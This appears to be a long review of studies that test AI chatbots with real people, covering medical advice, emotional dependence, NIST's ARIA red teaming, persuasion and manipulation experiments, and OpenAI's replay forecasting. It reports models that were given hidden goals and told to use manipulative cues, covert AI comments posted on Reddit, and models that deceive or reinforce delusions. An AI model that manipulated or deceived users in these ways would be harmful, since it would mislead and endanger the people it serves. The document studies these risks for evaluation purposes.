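Each participant read a scenario and imagined having the symptoms. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios contained irrelevant details, such as the student's degree subject, so participants had to work out what to tell the chatbot. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

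The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. Control participants could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's, so the trial compared chatbots with good, free health information.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often as these participants, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users had named one, that ratio would mean about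 47% of the control group did.

The scoring may explain some of the fall from 94.9%. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had more chances to be right. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, because each scenario had one best answer. On that measure the fall was about 12 points, and for Llama 3 alone it was small enough to be due to chance.

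Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not reliably reflect how much the chatbots had helped them. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, even though they had made no better choices and had named fewer relevant conditions.

### Where the information was lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions. The table shows how often at least one appeared at each stage.

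| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, results fell by about 26 percentage points from the first stage to the second, and by at least 34 more from the second to the third. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, though the margins of error for the conversation results overlap.

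The first loss happened largely because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it occurred.

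Two participants described the student's headache to GPT-4o in very similar words, including the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that it came on suddenly. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, even though sudden onset is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache started.

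The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling a partial US phone number and then Australia's emergency number. In another, a model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem.

The second loss happened after the model had suggested a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance. One participant trusted the answer because the AI "seemed pretty confident". A few handled errors well, including one who corrected the model after it misread the symptoms in the kidney stone scenario.

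Better follow-up questions would help with the first loss, and clearly stating which explanation matters most and what to do about it would help with the second. A grader who checked only whether the right condition appeared somewhere in the conversation would miss the second loss.

### What exam questions and simulated patients predicted

For the exam test, the researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the human pass mark of about 60%. In 56 of 60 comparisons, a model's score on the questions was higher than the score of the participants who used it. In several cases, a model scored over 80% while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

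Exam scores were largely unrelated to how well users did, so a developer could not have predicted users' performance by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam score. A high score on questions about pneumonia, for example, gave little indication of whether users would handle the pneumonia scenario well.

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and avoid inventing symptoms. This simulated patient received the same scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions.

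| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced some of the fall in naming conditions but none of the fall in choosing an action. The simulated patients also varied much less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the best action or all ten missed it.

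The researchers checked whether the simulation at least identified the harder scenarios by calculating the slope of a line relating simulated scores to human ones. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than another, people did too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the choice of action. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which means there was no relationship between simulated and human scores.

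These estimates are rough. Each slope is based on ten scenarios, and most have a margin of error of 0.3 or more, so the trial could have missed a weak relationship. The simulator was also simple, using a single short prompt, and Dou and colleagues got much closer to human results by giving simulators detailed profiles of real users. The trial is therefore strong evidence against relying on a simulator that nobody has checked against people, but weaker evidence against simulation in general.

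### Whether newer models do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between 21 August and 14 October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three they tested. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to current assistants. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but didn't know whether people using them would do better too.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) looks at the first of the two losses. It describes a "preformulation gap" between what a patient first says and a case that is ready to diagnose, which doctors close by taking a history. In a classic outpatient study it cites, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

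The paper tests models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with and without a short instruction about how to begin a consultation. It checks whether they ask key questions first, correct unsafe plans, judge urgency sensibly when unsure and leave a summary a clinician could use. Given Bean and colleagues' trial, these are the right behaviours to look for. But the test examines only the models, so it can't show whether a patient would answer the questions properly or follow the advice.

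Some studies still use simulated patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (November 2026) tested tools that sort emergency patients by urgency, using GPT-5.2 as one of the tools, as the patient and as a grader. People also rated some of the results. When the same model is both tool and patient, the patient may describe symptoms in the way the tool handles best, and people who rate the finished conversation can't correct for that.

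Neither study measures what patients decide, so neither confirms or overturns the 2024 result. The problem may persist in models newer than GPT-4o, since GPT-5 also did much worse on patients' follow-up questions than on their opening ones in *ThReadMed-QA*. But a model that asks good questions could still change the result considerably, and testing that would require a new trial with such a model.

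### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Bean and colleagues' participants each used a chatbot for one or two scenarios, too briefly to grow dependent on it. Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people for 28 days in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). Their trial was the randomised part of the research on emotional use of chatbots that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025.

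Participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation: any topic, a daily personal topic (such as what the person was most grateful for) or a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology). This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

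Questionnaires measured loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4), time spent with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5), and problematic use. Emotional dependence covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use.

After adjusting for how long people talked, the researchers found that people who used either voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower on loneliness and 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence than people who used text. People assigned personal topics scored 0.03 points higher on loneliness than those who could discuss anything, but 0.06 points lower on dependence. These differences are statistically significant but very small on scales of four or five points.

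Adjusting for time also creates a problem, because the version people used affected how long they talked. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If the engaging voice made people more dependent by keeping them talking longer, the adjustment would remove that effect and make the voice look safer than it was.

An automatic classifier labelled 47% of the text replies as empathetic, against 43% of the engaging voice's replies and 29% of the neutral voice's. Text replies also more often reminded users to look after themselves and to value human contact. A grader who saw only the replies would probably have preferred the text replies, but text users ended up slightly more dependent.

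Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their first scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of resulting from it.

### What the four-week trial could not detect

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the trial but also spent less time with other people. Fang and colleagues can't attribute either change to ChatGPT because they had no group without a chatbot, and holidays or the season could have had the same effect. In an earlier week-long study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell even in the control group. The study still found a benefit because, on four of the seven days, people were significantly less lonely after using the companion chatbot than the control group was.

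The trial could also have missed dependence that developed quickly. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the researchers first measured loneliness and socialising at the start, but emotional dependence and problematic use only after the first week. Any dependence that appeared in that week became part of the baseline.

The trial was also poorly suited to measuring severe harm. OpenAI put the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at 0.15%. At that rate, 981 participants would include one or two such people, too few to compare nine groups. Even if no participant had experienced a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as one in 330. The trial's heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, while Allan Brooks's transcripts from less than a month run to more than a million words.

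### NIST's three tests of the same applications

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine tests that involve people with tests that don't. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which NIST put seven applications submitted by five organisations through model testing (with fixed prompts), red teaming and field testing.

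All three kinds of test used the same harmless tasks as stand-ins for more serious ones:

- In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. A spoiler stood for private or dangerous information.
- In Meal Planner, it had to respect the user's diet, as a stand-in for the risks of personalisation.
- In Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel information. Red teamers tried to make it state falsehoods confidently, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu.

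An application could also break the rules by withholding something it was allowed to share, which guards against a system passing by refusing everything.

Trained annotators labelled the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST used what it calls a measurement tree to combine these into a score from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. *Branching Out* (2025) describes the method, which keeps the separate results visible beneath the total. The table gives NIST's (2025) published example scores for the validity and reliability of three of the applications. The last row gives the field test scores recalculated as the average of only the five annotator items also used in model testing.

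| Test | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Field testing, shared items only | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

Field testing gave a higher risk score than model testing for the travel and TV applications, but a much lower one for the meal planner. When both tests use the same items (last row), the differences go in the same direction in all three cases, but the gap for the TV application shrinks from 2.00 points to 0.59. Most of the original gap came from the questionnaires and from extra items that the model test didn't include.

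The meal planner's result may be due to unusually awkward fixed prompts. They were requests for hamburgers and hot dogs that were vegetarian, then suitable for someone with nut allergies, then "the more raw, the better", then safe for someone with coeliac disease. Field testers asked about their own diets, which were probably simpler. Fixed prompts can therefore overstate a problem as well as miss one, so a developer can't correct for real use by always adding a few points to the score.

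NIST warns against comparing the three applications, because each did a different task. It also reports its scores without margins of error and is still working on how to include uncertainty. Even these mild tasks were hard to judge. When annotators assessed whether an application had broken a rule, 111 of their 741 uncalibrated answers were "unable to determine".

In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of such an evaluation. NIST doesn't recommend one testing method over another or set thresholds, so an organisation that follows the manual would still have to decide what counts as a pass.

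### Panels alongside scripted runs

Schwartz and Waters, who both worked on the plan for the ARIA pilot, have since proposed a larger programme at Virginia State University, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME). They want panels of thousands of people to carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems while software runs the same tasks through scripted conversations.

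People and language models would then label both sets of conversations using the same criteria. Suppose an assistant handles a travel booking correctly in 90% of scripted runs, but only 60% of panel members end up with the right booking. The records would show whether the other 40% misunderstood the replies, gave up or corrected something that was already right. Bean and colleagues had to work this out from transcripts after their trial, whereas FRAME would ask panel members to record it as they went.

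The proposal has some weaknesses. Panel members would describe their own experience, so someone who had come to believe a falsehood might report that everything went well. FRAME would also use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, as ARIA did. A task about guarding TV spoilers can test whether a system keeps a secret, but it can't show how the system affects someone who is already suicidal or delusional.

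### Whether to require trials before release

In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, a senior author of the medical trial, compares testing with people to the clinical trials that regulators require for new medicines. Bean and colleagues make a slightly weaker recommendation in the paper itself, asking developers, policymakers and regulators to consider such testing as a foundation for evaluating these systems.

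Schwartz and Waters, by contrast, liken current AI tests to clinical trials that lack only the later monitoring. The two views are compatible because most AI tests involve no users, who would be the equivalent of patients in a trial. Tests that consist only of prompts and replies therefore lack both the tr ​ial stage and the later monitoring that medicine has.

A drug stays the same after its trial, but a company can change a chatbot's model, instructions or memory every few weeks. A trial result could therefore go out of date soon after release, and a rule would have to specify which changes require a new trial. Doctors also set a drug's dose, while chatbot users decide for themselves how long to talk.

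A company that trains large models could easily afford short trials. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, and the doctors, researchers and software cost more than that. Collecting the data took less than eight weeks, even though a technical fault forced the researchers to replace 98 participants, and a company could recruit faster. Each trial would need new scenarios, because the researchers have published theirs and newer models may have been trained on them.

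Delay is a stronger objection when the harm builds up slowly, because the trial must last long enough for the harm to appear. Rare harms add to the delay because they require more participants. Suppose 0.15% of people would show signs of suicidal planning during a trial anyway, and a chatbot doubled that rate. Researchers would need about 16,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company could reach that number more easily by comparing versions among its live users, but it would have to release the system to some of the public first.

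The ethical problem is the hardest to solve, because the people most at risk are the ones a cautious researcher would leave out. Bean and colleagues used invented patients to limit the risk to participants, so they learned nothing about how people decide while frightened or in pain. Researchers who excluded people with a history of psychosis would learn little about delusions. Even if nobody tests the system with vulnerable people, they will use it after release, without a clinician watching or any plan for stopping.

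Bean and colleagues suggest running more realistic trials only after a system succeeds in written scenarios. Researchers could also recruit people who already use an assistant and give some of them the new version, so that taking part adds less risk. Both approaches would still need preset rules for ending the trial and clinicians to monitor participants.

The case for a compulsory trial is strongest for products that offer medical advice to the public. A scenario trial is cheap, takes weeks and puts nobody in danger. A reasonable pass mark is that people using the chatbot do at least as well as a control group using a search engine. By that standard, all three models in the 2024 trial would have failed at naming conditions. Requiring a month-long trial for emotional dependence before every update would cause long delays and still miss the rarest harms. It would make more sense to require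 one when a company adds something likely to change how people relate to the assistant, such as a new voice or long-term memory.

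## Experiments on persuasion and manipulation

The medical and four-week trials measured how people fared with ordinary chatbots. In persuasion experiments, researchers give the chatbot a view to promote, often without telling participants, and measure whether participants move towards it.

To measure a model's efficacy at persuasion, researchers have to check what people believe or do after reading its replies, because the same words may persuade one person and not another. Graders who read only the replies can count the model's attempts (its propensity) but can't tell whether they worked.

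*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses that judgment, for example by exaggerating a danger or misrepresenting the evidence. On this view, manipulation wrongs someone even when it fails. The researchers call this "process harm" and measure it by propensity. They use "outcome harm" for cases where the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off, with efficacy as a proxy.

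### Nine studies with Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. In each country, they ran studies on public policy, finance and health. In the policy studies, participants considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they compared two invented supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects.

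Everyone first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned people to three groups. The first talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and was told to use manipulative tactics. The second talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The third used no AI and turned over cards whose arguments favoured one side.

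After at least five exchanges, or after reading the cards, participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements did not exist, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

The table shows the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the study's published results. People who began on the opposite side count as having switched if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. The others count as more convinced if they moved at least half the remaining distance to their end of the scale.

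| Subject and outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: more convinced | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: switched funds | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: more convinced | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
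| Finance: invested a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: switched supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: more convinced | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial pack | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The model changed far more people's views about money than the cards did. The largest odds ratio that Akbulut and colleagues report is 4.76, for people who became more convinced about a fund after talking to the model told to manipulate. This corresponds to a rise from 17% to 49%, or just under three times as many people. The effects on policy views were smaller but still clear.

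Actions changed less than beliefs. Compared with the cards, the two versions of the model raised petition signing by five to seven percentage points and investment of the bonus by eight to ten. No other action changed significantly. Some of these actions are also weak evidence of harm. A careful person might ask to see a professional adviser. Participants put the bonus into whatever split of the funds they had chosen, so investing it may show confidence in the plan more than obedience to the model.

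In health, the AI did significantly better than the cards on only one measure, when the model told to manipulate made more people switch supplements. The model given only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at making people more convinced. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary of the work, says the AI was least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but the model told to manipulate made a larger share of people switch on health than on policy, so an efficacy score depends heavily on what the developer compares the model with. The health cards were harder to beat, perhaps because they imitated reviews from people who had tried the supplements. Participants also found the model less helpful and more repetitive on health, possibly because of its built-in safeguards.

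Responses also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in five of 12. On health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to act, although fewer of them became more convinced. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not hold in another. But these comparisons pool all three groups, including people who saw only the cards, so the differences could reflect general habits, such as a greater readiness to sign petitions. They don't show that the AI had a different effect in India.

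### What a count of manipulative cues misses

For the policy studies, a language model searched Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, disparaging an out-group, and making users doubt their other sources of information. Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal and no instruction to manipulate. The two versions still did about equally well on all four policy outcomes.

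The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the grader. In finance and health, telling the model to manipulate significantly raised three of the eight outcomes, most clearly the share of people who switched supplements. If the model also used more cues in those conversations, cue frequency would have predicted success there. The evidence therefore supports the researchers' conclusion that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy, but not the stronger claim that the two are unrelated.

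The link with belief change varied by cue. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations that disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. No cue was significantly linked to what people did. Some of these correlations may reflect reverse causation, since a model might appeal to fear because the person is already resisting.

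The counts are uncertain because the grader, which was right about 94.8% of clear examples, matched human raters on only 57.3% of a deliberately difficult set. Simulated users also made the problem look worse. The model told to manipulate used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to them, more than twice the rate with people.

A developer can still use cue counts to check whether a model attempts manipulation and whether a repair reduced it, which matters if the attempt is wrong in itself. But the counts are a poor guide to how many people a model will persuade. On policy topics, they would make the model told to manipulate look more than three times as dangerous as the one with only a hidden goal. A model that relied on false statistics instead of fear or guilt might pass a test based on these counts because it would show hardly any cues.

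### Personal details or dense facts

An assistant that knows its user can also choose arguments to suit that person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular personalities or moral values. Across seven studies with 1,788 participants, the matched message did better in 30 of 33 tests, and the difference was statistically significant in 20 of them.

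In the last study, the researchers created an individual advert for each person based on personality tests taken months earlier. Those who first saw a personalised advert for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than those who first saw a generic one. Personalised adverts for trainers made no significant difference. Nobody bought anything, so these results show only what people said they would do. Most of the other tests compared messages written for different kinds of people. Such comparisons don't show that tailoring would beat a neutral message, since an introvert may prefer the introvert's advert partly because the extravert's advert puts her off.

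In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of tailoring arguments to the individual in short debates with 900 participants. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when they debated GPT-4 with these details than when they debated a person without them.

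That figure combines the effect of facing an AI with the effect of tailoring. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details tests tailoring directly, and the original paper reported a significant difference. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) fixed a calculation error. In the corrected results, the details raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the margin of error runs from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise, so the experiment can't establish that tailoring made GPT-4 more persuasive.

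Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a far larger test, with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. They tried three ways of tailoring:

- They put the participant's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with personal data about the participants.
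- They trained a second model to use such data to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

On average, tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point.

Facts made a larger difference. A model told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, while one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Across persuasion strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026) supports the explanation that facts help persuade people. In that experiment, an AI was about equally effective at talking people out of conspiracy beliefs whether it kept its replies short, admitted that it was trying to persuade them, or provided only facts and counterarguments. It did clearly worse only when told to avoid evidence and reasoned argument.

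A reply full of factual claims can look like rational persuasion even when some of the claims are wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The errors don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling another model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive. GPT-4o may have made more errors because it produced so many claims. People still received more false information, and counting the eight manipulative cues could fail to detect it.

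Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, also found signs that the volume of information matters. Elite debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition, moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than AI did, even after about eight hours of paid research. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. The researchers later coached debaters, and the AI's advantage over them disappeared when it was limited to human length and speed.

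### Why the results on tailoring differ

"Personalisation" refers to different things in these studies. Matz and colleagues matched an advert to a personality trait, Salvi and colleagues supplied demographic details, and Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the model people's opinions and their reasons for them. The measured effect also depends on what the personalised version is compared with. In a conversation, an untailored model soon receives much of the information it needs, because the person disagrees and explains why. An advert can't respond, so information supplied in advance may improve it more.

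The studies also differed in how many facts the model could present. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Hackenburg and colleagues set no such limit, and GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information. Personal details may matter more when a model can make only one or two points and has to choose them well.

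Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, caution against reading too much into their earlier finding that demographic tailoring made political messages no more persuasive. They had tested one model and one prompting method, and they thought other methods might work. The later study tested more methods and still found small effects. It provides much stronger evidence about short political conversations than the debate experiment does. It doesn't overturn the results on adverts, which involve different messages and outcomes.

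### From changed opinions to real actions

Most persuasion studies measure only opinions, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions. Across two studies with 14,779 British adults, participants talked to an AI and could then sign a petition on a separate website with their name and email address. Persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, compared with conversations about a neutral topic.

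The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second study, instructing the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A test that measured only opinions would miss much of this effect on supporters.

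The study compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so it could have missed a moderate relationship between opinions and actions. Signing a petition also involves little effort or risk, and the researchers paid people to take part. The result is a good reason to measure actions separately, but it is weak evidence about decisions with serious consequences, such as leaving a job or stopping medication.

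### Memory and an established relationship

None of these experiments tested an assistant that someone had used for months. Such an assistant might remember which arguments had persuaded that person before, or have earned their trust by giving good advice on other subjects. A few studies from 2026 come closer to testing this.

*Tailored to you* followed 992 people through five daily conversations about relationships. Some used a model with memory, which received summaries of their earlier sessions, some used one that received a summary of a questionnaire, and the rest used one with neither. People felt closer to the model as the days passed, but memory did not speed this up. Sharing of personal details increased faster among people who used the model with memory, which would give a persuader more information to use. In a final task, they also accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions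 than people without personalisation did, but no more of its impossible ones. These differences were small and the researchers did not correct them for the number of outcomes tested, so they could be due to chance. The models were also giving advice, not covertly promoting a view.

In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each talked to the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, participants reported how far their opinion had changed and how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. The data can show how responses develop over repeated conversations. But the experiment randomly varied which model participants talked to and did not vary the model's memory, so it can't isolate the effect of memory. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, and those who stayed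 may have been unusually willing to talk to an AI.

Other researchers have built persuaders with memory or detailed profiles but have mostly evaluated the conversations themselves, not their effects on people. *MERIT* (2026) describes an agent that remembers earlier sessions, and evaluators rated it highly for consistency and for using what it knew about a persona. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a model judged persuasive dialogues and gave higher scores when the persuader could see the client's full profile. Neither result shows that a real person would change their mind. A judge may reward an argument for fitting a profile even if the person profiled would find the argument intrusive.

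A more direct test would recruit people who already use an assistant with memory and switch the memory off for a random half of them. All participants would discuss a harmless question with the assistant, which had been told to take a side. The researchers would need to ask participants for their opinions again later, because persuasion fades. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month.

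### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich sought more realism by experimenting on people without their knowledge or consent. Between late 2024 and early 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions and publicly credit comments that change their minds. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI-written comments.

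The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. They said the AI had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. For some comments, another model had inferred the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. A draft paper reported that the AI comments earned credit three to six times as often as human ones. After users and moderators protested, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university issued a warning to the lead researcher.

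The experiment had advantages that paid studies lack. People had chosen the topics themselves, held the opinions sincerely and had no reason to please a researcher. But some were discussing painful experiences with someone they believed had suffered similarly, and they could not refuse to take part or withdraw. The researchers also had no way to notice or help someone the comments had upset.

Deception alone does not explain the objection. Akbulut and colleagues invented charities and hid the model's goal, but participants had agreed to take part in a study and learned the truth at the end. The petition experiments measured real actions by volunteers who knew they were talking to an AI. Researchers can therefore get much of the realism without secretly testing the public, though they cannot observe how people behave when those people believe nobody is studying them.

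### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

Leading developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a set level. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the tracked categories. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

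Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. According to King, the level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically change beliefs and behaviors" in ways that could lead to severe harm. DeepMind calls the level exploratory and tests models such as Gemini 3 Pro against it using the methods from the nine studies.

DeepMind's approach gives the company a reason to run trials with people before release. OpenAI's 2025 approach depended more on enforcing usage rules after release. Such rules can stop a campaign from openly using a chatbot to canvass voters, but they don't show how persuasive a new model is. Trials can measure that, provided the company decides in advance how large an effect would delay a release.

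Both approaches deal mainly with someone using a model to influence others. But nobody had given ChatGPT the goal of convincing Allan Brooks that he had made a world-changing discovery. In the nine studies, Gemini had a side to promote in every conversation with a participant. The researchers also tested a model told simply to help someone decide, but only in simulated conversations, where 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative cue. They did not measure how often such a model leads real people to a false belief.

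## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

Replay starts from conversations that people have already had, so it is closer to ordinary use than persuasion experiments, in which researchers choose the topic and give the model its goal. Because of that setup, researchers can't use those experiments to measure how often a model misbehaves when people use it for their own purposes. OpenAI piloted replay as an extra check on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which came out in March 2026, and Williams and colleagues published a full account of the method in June.

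### How a replay works

Suppose a teacher has been planning a school trip with GPT-5.2 and, in her sixth message, asks what 43 coach tickets at £18.50 will cost. OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4, which it has not yet released, would behave in conversations like hers. Williams and colleagues work in five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations, after software has removed identifying details. They keep everything up to the chosen message, including GPT-5.2's earlier replies, and discard the rest.
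2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add anything new to their list, fix the grader's instructions for each behaviour and count the replies it flags. The flagged share is their forecast for the release.
5. After release, they run the same graders on GPT-5.4's real conversations and compare the rates.

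The last step lets the company check how well its test worked. Williams and colleagues usually express a forecast's error as the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller. If a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2. A count of zero could make this ratio infinite, so they add half a case to each count and one reply to each sample. A count of zero in 200,000 replies then gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

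The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out private reasoning before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven involved disallowed or sensitive content, such as helping with self-harm or reinforcing a delusion. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a search. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled only the last reply in each conversation and could read the model's reasoning when judging deception.

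The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome; they reconstructed the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts afterwards. They registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before release, then improved the software and replaced those forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. OpenAI therefore did not have the final versions when it decided to release the model. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the day after the replacement.

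### Large changes and small ones

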